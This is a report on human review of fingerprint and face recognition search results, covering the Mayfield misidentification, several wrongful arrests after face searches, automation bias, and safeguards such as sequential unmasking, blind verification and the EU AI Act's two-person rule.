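On 13 April, the FBI learned that Spanish examiners had compared the print with Mayfield's and reported a negative result. Two days later, before finding out why, the FBI Laboratory said it was "absolutely confident" in its identification. Wieners flew to Madrid to explain it. The Spanish examiners told him that they had found eight similarities and several differences, including in the upper left part of the print. The Americans left expecting the Spanish police to accept the identification, but Spanish officials later said that nobody on their side had agreed with it.

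By then the examiners also knew that Mayfield was a Muslim, had represented a convicted terrorist in a child custody case, and had contacts with suspected terrorists. The inspector general found that they had known none of this when they made the identification, but that it probably contributed to their failure to reconsider. One examiner admitted that the laboratory might have been more sceptical if the man had been someone like the "Maytag Repairman", a harmless figure from American advertising.

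Agents watched Mayfield around the clock and secretly searched his home and office. In April, an FBI supervisor wrote that they had found nothing to link him to the bombing. The supervisor leaned towards the theory that Mayfield had touched the bag in the United States and somebody else had taken it to Europe, rather than doubting the fingerprint match.

The FBI arrested Mayfield on 6 May. On 19 May, a court-appointed fingerprint expert agreed with the FBI, and the Spanish police announced that they had identified Daoud. The court released Mayfield to home detention the next day, and the FBI withdrew its identification on 24 May.

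### What the inspector general blamed

The DOJ Office of the Inspector General blames the search system only for finding an exceptionally close look-alike. Daoud's prints were not in the database, so every candidate on the list was wrong. The other main causes were the examiners' mistakes. They reasoned backwards from Mayfield's print, trusted tiny details and ambiguous points, explained away differences, and did not properly re-examine the print after the Spanish objection.

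Several members of an international panel of experts thought the examiners had been overconfident in the search system's power. The inspector general disagreed. The examiners knew that many searches lead to no identification, and Green had searched for at least seven other prints from the Madrid investigation without declaring a match. The system had also given him a list of candidates rather than a single answer. Mayfield ranked fourth on that list, which supports the inspector general's view, since an examiner who simply deferred to the scores would have chosen the first candidate.

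The inspector general found no compelling evidence that knowing Green's conclusion biased Massey, mainly because the court's expert had reached the same conclusion without any pressure from FBI colleagues. This argument is weak because the court had asked the expert to review the FBI's identification, so the expert presumably knew the answer too. Howard and colleagues found that a known answer can influence people even when it comes from a stranger. Massey declined to be interviewed, and the FBI had not required him to record his reasons, so whether Green's conclusion influenced him remains an open question.

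The case is therefore poor evidence of automation bias. The algorithm's role was to produce the candidate for comparison, and without the search nobody would have compared an Oregon lawyer's fingerprints with the print from Madrid.

### Two arrests after face searches

Some face searches have led to arrests after much less scrutiny than the Madrid print received. *Arrested by AI* (MacMillan, Ovalle and Schaffer, The Washington Post, 2025) describes how Matthew Shute, a transit police detective, looked for two men who had beaten a security guard on a train platform near St. Louis. After studying grainy surveillance videos without identifying anyone, Shute uploaded a still to a program that searched the mugshots of hundreds of thousands of people. The attacker in the still wore a hood and had a surgical mask over part of his face.

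The program returned several candidates, and Shute built a case against one of them, Christopher Gatlin. Shute later acknowledged that Gatlin had no apparent connection to the scene and no history of violence. City policy warned officers that such results were "nonscientific" and should not be the only basis for a decision.

Gatlin spent 17 months in jail according to the Kansas City Defender's *St. Louis Police Authoritarian AI Program Leads to Innocent Black Man Caged*, or about two years according to ID Tech's *Amazon named defendant in St. Louis Rekognition false-arrest suit* (2026). Prosecutors eventually dropped the case. Gatlin has since added Amazon Web Services to his lawsuit because the search used its Rekognition software. Amazon says its terms prohibit police from using the software in criminal investigations, but it recommended a threshold for police work during its earlier dispute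 with the ACLU.

A second case shows how a witness can appear to confirm a false match. According to the ACLU of Florida's *Florida man sues police over wrongful arrest*, a Jacksonville Sheriff's Office employee ran grainy surveillance photographs of a man who had tried to lure a child at a fast-food restaurant through a facial recognition program, which returned Robert Dillon as a possible match. A restaurant employee then picked Dillon's photograph from a line-up. The ACLU, which represents Dillon, says police obtained an arrest warrant using only these two pieces of evidence, so they apparently had no separate opinion from a facial examiner.

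Other evidence pointed away from Dillon, who lived more than 300 miles from the restaurant and told police he had never been to the town. The ACLU of Florida says the warrant application left this out, and also omitted that the suspect was a regular customer and that a search of number-plate cameras had not found Dillon's car near the restaurant. These are allegations in a lawsuit, and no court has yet ruled on them.

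ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026) argues that the false match tainted the line-up. The argument is sound in principle because the program selects people who resemble the culprit, so a witness who picks one of them may be responding to the same resemblance. Mock witnesses in Argueta and colleagues' study made this kind of mistake.

In a hypothetical example, a candidate from a search has a 20% chance of being the culprit, and a witness picks the real culprit from a line-up 60% of the time. If the witness would pick an ordinary innocent suspect 10% of the time, being picked raises the candidate's chance to 60%. If the innocent suspect is a look-alike whom the witness would pick 40% of the time, the chance rises only to 27%. A detective who treats the search and the witness as independent evidence will therefore greatly overestimate the chance that the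 candidate is the culprit.

### How many cases there are and what they leave out

Detroit police held Robert Williams for 30 hours in January 2020, in the first publicly reported US wrongful arrest involving facial recognition. The city settled his lawsuit in 2024, according to Open Casebook's *Excerpts from the Amended Complaint in Williams v. City of Detroit*. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026) reported over a dozen such US cases as of June 2026.

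TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026) reports that US Marshals arrested a Tennessee woman named Lipps at gunpoint in July 2025 while she was looking after four children. She is suing the city of Fargo, North Dakota, and a detective. Her complaint alleges that police treated the facial recognition search result as sufficient grounds for arrest and had no corroborating evidence, according to *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* (McConvey, 2026).

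In Kentucky, police arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for cheque fraud in 2024, and prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that a federal judge refused in November 2026 to dismiss Osorio's suit against the detective. The judge wrote that the constitution forbids arrests based on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", but did not decide whether the detective had relied on the face recognition match alone. Osorio alleges in his complaint that his local police department, like the one in St. Louis, already had a policy against arresting people on the basis of a match alone.

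A case from Reno looks more like automation bias. A casino's system flagged a gambler named Killinger as a "100 percent match" for a man the casino had banned. According to Futurism, Killinger's lawsuit alleges that the arresting officer accused him of using a fake identity document and refused to check the other identification he was carrying. If that is true, the officer gave a similarity score more weight than documents that could have settled the question. But the casino's security staff had already detained Killinger, so the officer may have been relying on their judgement as well as the software's match.

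All these cases became known because something went wrong. If a reviewer rejects a false candidate, nobody sues and no journalist investigates, so a collection of lawsuits can't show how often human review works. The known cases are also a minimum, because some people never learn that a face search led police to them, and others can't prove where they were at the time of the crime.

No one knows how many searches the police forces in these cases ran, or how many ended in a correct arrest. A dozen wrongful arrests in 10,000 searches would be a rate 1,000 times higher than a dozen in 10 million. Even reliable counts would not give the reviewers' error rate, which depends on how many false candidates they saw and how many they rejected.

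Case files also rarely show what the reviewer would have concluded without the algorithm. In most of these cases, the reviewer would never have seen the innocent person's photograph without it. Researchers could still estimate how convincing the pairs were by showing them to examiners who did not know their source. For example, they could mix the images from Gatlin's case with other pairs. If most examiners rejected the Gatlin pair or found the image unusable, the resemblance alone would not explain the detective's decision.

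### Searches by untrained staff

People other than detectives like Shute also search without specialist training. *Facial Recognition Services* (2023), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined how seven law enforcement agencies used commercial and non-profit search services between October 2019 and March 2022. The six agencies that could supply figures had run about 63,000 searches, about 60,000 of them when the agency did not require any training in face recognition.

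Some agencies offered training without requiring it. GAO found that 196 FBI employees had used Clearview AI, a service with more than 30 billion photographs from the internet, but only 10 of them had completed the bureau's optional 24-hour course on comparing faces. The FBI had told its own AI ethics council that staff in one unit had to take training before using the service, but it only recommended the training. Officials at three other agencies said their headquarters had not known that staff were using Clearview, because the staff had signed up for free trials.

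Homeland Security Investigations, part of the US immigration enforcement agency, made training compulsory in March 2021, but over the following year 15 of the 106 employees who used Clearview searched without having completed it. They ran 569 of the 2,689 searches, an average of about 38 each, compared with about 23 each for trained staff.

The Marshals Service has since cut its active accounts from 103 to three, and the FBI adopted a training requirement in December 2023. According to GAO, the FBI's training must follow guidance from a working group of facial identification specialists.

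The auditors counted courses and searches but did not test anyone's accuracy, so their figures don't show how many errors the lack of training caused. Some of the courses may also be too short to make much difference. The two at Homeland Security Investigations total about four and a half hours and cover policy, privacy and record-keeping as well as the limits of the technology. The passport reviewers in White and colleagues' test also had limited training and did no better than untrained people.

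## Procedures and rules meant to protect the examiner's independence

Training alone may not stop reviewers from relying on an algorithm's answer, so researchers and standards bodies have proposed changes to what reviewers see, when they see it and who checks their work. Most of these proposals come from fingerprint and other forensic laboratories. Nearly all of them take extra time, and few researchers have tested them on people who work with an algorithm.

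### Recording a judgement first

The examiners in the Mayfield case let features of his print influence what they saw in the latent print. Linear Sequential Unmasking is meant to prevent this by having the examiner study the crime-scene sample and record its features before seeing a suspect's sample. *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making* explains that the procedure then restricts changes to that first analysis and requires the examiner to document them. *Biased and Biasing* reports that the FBI Laboratory focused more on a linear approach partly in response to the Mayfield error.

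In 2021, Dror and Kukucka extended the procedure to all the information an expert receives and called it Linear Sequential Unmasking—Expanded (LSU-E). According to *Evaluating the validity of testimony*, LSU-E has experts start with the information that is least biasing, most objective and most relevant. CSAFE's *A Practical Tool for Information Management in Forensic Decisions* (2025) describes a worksheet that helps laboratories order information this way in casework.

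These criteria can conflict. A similarity score is relevant and more objective than a person's impression, but it may bias the reviewer. Stewart and Kukucka suggest hiding scores altogether or revealing them only after the reviewer has recorded a decision. Information irrelevant to the comparison, such as a criminal record, should stay hidden throughout. The table shows an invented face search in which the reviewer sees the scores late and rates each candidate from −3 (different people) to +3 (same person).

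| Stage | What the reviewer sees | What the reviewer records |
|---|---|---|
| Probe alone | A still from a shop camera, with its date | Left ear and jaw clear, nose blurred, forehead under a cap; usable but poor |
| Candidates | Six faces, one at a time and in random order, with no names, records or scores | B: −2, because the ear looks different. D: +1. The others: −3 |
| Scores | The six scores, with B's well above the rest | Nothing new, and the software locks the first ratings |
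| Second look | The probe and B again | B: changed from −2 to +1 after seeing the score, because the turned head could explain the difference in the ear |

A supervisor can see from this record that B's rating rose by three points after the reviewer saw the score, but not whether the change was right. The score may have prompted the reviewer to correct a mistake, or the reviewer may have used the turned head as an excuse to follow the score. Stewart and Kukucka accept that the procedure would not necessarily prevent bias, but it would make the score's influence easier to see.

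The experiments on the timing of advice give little reason to expect more than that. Ng's professionals followed wrong labels even after giving their own answers, and Kokje and colleagues' volunteers were about as accurate with delayed advice as with immediate advice. No published trial seems to have compared searches with and without LSU-E. Its main drawback is the time it takes, since the reviewer has to compare every candidate before using the algorithm's scores.

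### Hiding scores and shuffling candidates

The Dutch national police have built part of this sequence into their fingerprint system. Gibb and Riemen report that examiners must finish analysing a latent print before they see a candidate's print, and that the system hides names and most case information. Examiners also don't handle cases from their own region. They still see each candidate's score.

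Stewart and Kukucka cite Gibb and Riemen in support of removing the scores and shuffling the list, but Gibb and Riemen say only that the Dutch police are considering this and that it needs more research. Dror and Wertheim's experiments only weakly support shuffling, because they did not consistently show that rank changes examiners' conclusions.

Shuffling can also add a lot of work. Suppose the right print is on a list of 20 candidates, in first place 95% of the time and otherwise equally likely to be in any other place. An examiner who works down the ranked list and stops at the match makes about 1.5 comparisons on average, compared with 10.5 if the list is shuffled. If the right print is absent, the examiner makes 20 comparisons either way.

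Hiding the scores may also reduce accuracy. *Next Generation Identification system* reports that, in the FBI's internal tests of its fingerprint search algorithm, the difference between the first and second candidates' scores was the best indicator that the first candidate was the right one. The algorithm's greater accuracy has also let examiners compare fewer candidates per search.

As a hypothetical example, suppose the first candidate is right in 98% of searches with a large score gap and in 10% of those with a small one. An examiner's own comparison favours a match by 20 to 1. Combined with the large gap, that gives odds of 980 to 1 that the prints match. Combined with the small gap, it gives odds of only about 2 to 1. An examiner who can't see the scores can't tell these two situations apart, and so misses a useful warning about a possible look-alike. (The calculation exaggerates the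 benefit somewhat, because it treats the examiner's comparison and the score gap as independent, although both depend on the same prints.)

Stewart and Kukucka object that bias can lead an examiner to the right answer for the wrong reasons, and that a court may then count the same evidence twice. Their argument is strong for criminal records, which contain no information about whether two faces match, but weaker for scores, which do. The risk of double counting remains, but a laboratory can reduce it by reporting what the examiner concluded before and after seeing the score.

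A laboratory can also use scores without showing them to the examiner. It can combine them with the examiner's rating by formula, or use them to choose which pairs need human review, as in selective fusion. The software can also withhold candidates with low scores. In archived guidance, the US Department of Justice advises police to set a minimum similarity score for candidates and override it only in urgent circumstances. The department is less specific about showing scores to reviewers, advising agencies only to consider the benefits and risks.

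### Blind verification

In open verification, the second examiner knows what the first concluded, as the verifiers in the Mayfield case did. For all face searches, Stewart and Kukucka recommend blind verification, in which the second examiner knows neither the first examiner's conclusion nor what is in their notes.

US recommendations published by NIST say that a second examiner should verify all fingerprint decisions, and must verify at least identifications, exclusions and conclusions that support a common source. They make open verification the default but let laboratories choose another method depending on the case. By contrast, a toolmark standard, also published by NIST, forbids telling the verifier the first examiner's conclusion, but says that withholding it may be impractical when the verifier works from the first examiner's photographs.

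The fingerprint recommendations also call for an "independent examination". In comments published by the American Academy of Forensic Sciences, one reviewer objected that an open verification is not independent if the second examiner already knows the answer. The objection is sound even if the second examiner redoes all the work.

Blind verification should make it easier for the second examiner to disagree, but nobody has shown how many errors it prevents. OSAC's *Blind Verifications in Friction Ridge Examinations* (2025), from the US committees that develop forensic standards, says it is unclear whether blind verification is more accurate than open verification. It found no complete, well-designed and published study comparing the benefits and drawbacks of the two, and acknowledges that OSAC's own documents recommend blind verification in several situations without such data.

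When two Dutch verifiers disagree, three more examiners may study the print separately and then discuss it, which brings the total to eight people. If they still disagree, the most cautious opinion prevails. Because this process takes so much work, the laboratory first asks the police whether they need it. Often they don't, because other prints have already identified the same person.

Biometric Update's *Danish forensic procedure addresses subjectivity in face biometrics investigations* reports that a full face comparison under Denmark's double-blind procedure takes half a day. If UK police did just one such comparison for each of their roughly 25,000 monthly searches, they would need about 600 full-time examiners. Agencies would therefore have to reserve the procedure for the few candidates who might be arrested or charged.

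The Dutch procedure also shows how hard it is to keep a verifier fully blind. The two verifiers don't know each other's conclusions, but they receive a print only after an earlier examiner has reported a likely match, and they see only the candidate that examiner chose. They can therefore guess that a colleague thinks the prints match.

### Adding known non-matches

Verifiers could no longer safely assume that a colleague had found a match if the laboratory added pairs that it knows don't match. If one pair in five were planted, verifiers would have to make 25% more comparisons, but the planted pairs would also show how often each verifier makes a false identification.

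Stewart and Kukucka suggest adding people who could not have committed the crime, such as similar-looking people who had already died, to the candidate lists from face searches. Choosing one of them would clearly be an error, as it is when a witness picks a volunteer from a police line-up. Without these additions, every face on the list belongs to a possible suspect, so a wrong choice looks the same as a right one. Stewart and Kukucka cite related proposals from other forensic fields, but no trial with face searches.

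Suppose each list contains five candidates and five people known to be innocent, all equally similar to the culprit. If reviewers choose a known innocent in 4% of searches, they probably choose a wrong candidate in roughly 4% too. In practice, this estimate would tend to be too low, because the candidates are the closest look-alikes in a very large database, while the known innocents come from a smaller collection of people who had died and would usually be less convincing. A longer list may also cause reviewers to miss more true matches.

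Laboratories can also plant whole test cases among real ones, a practice called blind proficiency testing. Gardner and Neuman (2023), in *Perceptions of blind proficiency testing among latent print examiners*, note that authorities have recommended this several times. Laboratories have been slow to adopt it, although some now use it in almost all their disciplines.

### Training and selecting reviewers

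Training could make people better at comparing faces or help them resist advice. Stewart and Kukucka cite research that found training improved accuracy only slightly and inconsistently, but Edakoth and colleagues cite evidence that inexperienced reviewers become more accurate when told to focus on particular facial features.

Training seems less likely to prevent bias. Stewart and Kukucka found only one direct comparison of forensic experts and novices, in which misleading information affected experienced crime scene investigators and students equally at a mock crime scene. Warnings about bias are easy to give, but Fysh and Bindemann's students could not fully ignore labels even when told to.

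Experience may help accuracy, but only among people who compare faces often. *When Facial Recognition Technology (FRT) Goes Wrong* (Fitzgerald, 2026) breaks down Heyer and colleagues' results by workload. The 150 novices made errors 19% of the time. Among the 99 professionals, the error rate was 24% for those who did 1 to 10 comparisons a day, 18% for 11 to 50, and 10% for more than 50. Practice may explain this pattern, or managers may give more work to the most accurate people.

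An agency can test applicants and choose the best without guessing at the cause. Curley and colleagues warn against identifying super-recognisers from a single test or from people's own opinion of their ability. A high score on one test can be luck. Someone whose true accuracy is 80% has about an 8% chance of scoring at least 90% on a 40-pair test, but only about a 0.6% chance of doing so on two separate tests.

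Selecting examiners requires repeated testing and shrinks the pool of recruits. It may raise accuracy, but it doesn't necessarily protect independence, since the professionals in Ng's study followed wrong labels about as much as novices did. Agencies also can't rely on an established certificate, because the International Association for Identification (IAI) offers no certification in facial identification.

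### Professional guidance and testing standards

The Facial Identification Scientific Working Group (FISWG) writes guidance for people who compare faces. Its latest guidance on investigative leads is a draft that was open for public comment until 8 May 2026. An earlier draft guide on the subject was open for comment in 2023, according to Biometric Update's *Influential face biometrics group FISWG seeks feedback on 5 papers*.

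The 2026 draft, as quoted by Fitzgerald, requires every lead from a face search to carry a statement that it is "not a positive identification". Under the draft, police should not arrest anyone on the lead alone, or treat an eyewitness identification as sufficient corroboration. Detroit police adopted a similar rule in 2023. Such a rule might have prevented the arrest of Robert Dillon, if the ACLU's account of the evidence is right. The rule limits the harm from a reviewer's error but doesn't make the reviewer less likely to follow the algorithm.

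Other US standards mainly cover how people compare faces by hand. In August 2026, NIST listed a new edition of a guide to the facial features that examiners should compare. ASTM's *New Guide for Facial Comparison*, a planned overview of methods, explicitly excludes the use of face recognition algorithms. An examiner could therefore follow a recognised comparison method that gives no guidance on when to look at the algorithm's score.

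The ISO/IEC 19795 standards cover the testing of biometric systems. According to Edakoth and colleagues, the first part divides the process into data capture, signal processing, storage, comparison and decision. Other researchers have used these five stages to describe how much of the work a person or a machine does, so a tester could include a human reviewer in a test.

Tests usually measure the software alone. If a reviewer overlooks the right candidate, the identification rate reported by the National Physical Laboratory stays the same.

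### The EU's two-person rule

The clearest legal requirement for human verification is in paragraph 5 of *Article 14* of the EU's AI Act, which covers remote biometric identification systems, such as those used to look for wanted people in a crowd. An organisation may not act on an identification from such a system unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it.

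The two-person requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A country could exempt its police, while a private company using a similar system would still need two reviewers.

The requirement is also not yet in force. In July 2026, the EU postponed the rules for this category of high-risk system until 2 December 2027, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the change, cites delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national oversight. It also weakened the general duty to train staff. Organisations must now take measures that support their staff's understanding of AI, but they no longer have to ensure that staff understand it.

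Article 14 also requires designers to help reviewers remain aware of automation bias. The word "separately" in the two-person rule suggests that each reviewer should form an opinion, but the rule does not require either of them to judge the faces before learning that the system has reported a match. The recital reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya allows both reviewers to work for the same organisation, and one may operate the system.

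Two such reviewers are not independent checks on the algorithm, even if they never speak to each other, because its answer can push both towards the same error. The table shows how much this could matter if two of the invented reviewers from the earlier example must both accept each of 1,000 matches reported by an algorithm. (Seeing "same" raises each reviewer's acceptance rate from 80% to 90% for mated pairs and from 20% to 35% for non-mated ones.)

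| What both reviewers see | 10 of the 1,000 are false: false matches accepted | 10 are false: true matches rejected | 500 are false: false matches accepted | 500 are false: true matches rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces only | 0.4 | 356 | 20 | 180 |
| Faces and "same" | 1.2 | 188 | 61 | 95 |

Showing reviewers the answer triples the number of false matches that get through but almost halves the number of true matches they reject. At an airport gate where false matches are rare, showing the answer could spare many honest travellers a delay. In a police search where half the candidates are innocent, hiding it would protect 41 more people from a false match. Even reviewers who see only the faces are not fully independent, because they may find the same pairs difficult. The table does not account for this, so it probably understates how many false matches both reviewers would accept.

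### The rules for UK police

The promised UK law on police face searches had not taken effect by early December 2026, so forces relied on general law, their own policies and national police guidance. The Home Office (2026) updated its instructions for searching passport and immigration photographs in August, but these cover requests from its own teams, not from the police. The Forensic Science Regulator (2020) has issued guidance on cognitive bias in forensic work.

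The investigating officer reviews possible matches after the trained user has done so. This second check is not blind if the officer receives the candidate the user selected. The officer may also know about the suspect's record or movements, which can help the investigation but makes the officer a poor independent judge of whether the faces match.

### Whether agencies must measure the combined system

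No rule seems to require an agency to measure how accurate its reviewers and algorithm are together. The EU's two-person rule requires competent reviewers but sets no limit on the errors they may make. A separate OSAC publication explains how to study the accuracy of forensic examinations, but it is only advice. The UK's promised bias tests could fill part of the gap if they cover reviewers' decisions as well as the software.

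An agency could still test the combined system by planting mated and non-mated pairs in its normal workload and counting the errors that remain after review. It could also compare reviewers who see the scores with reviewers who don't, to learn whether hiding the scores does more good than harm on its own material.
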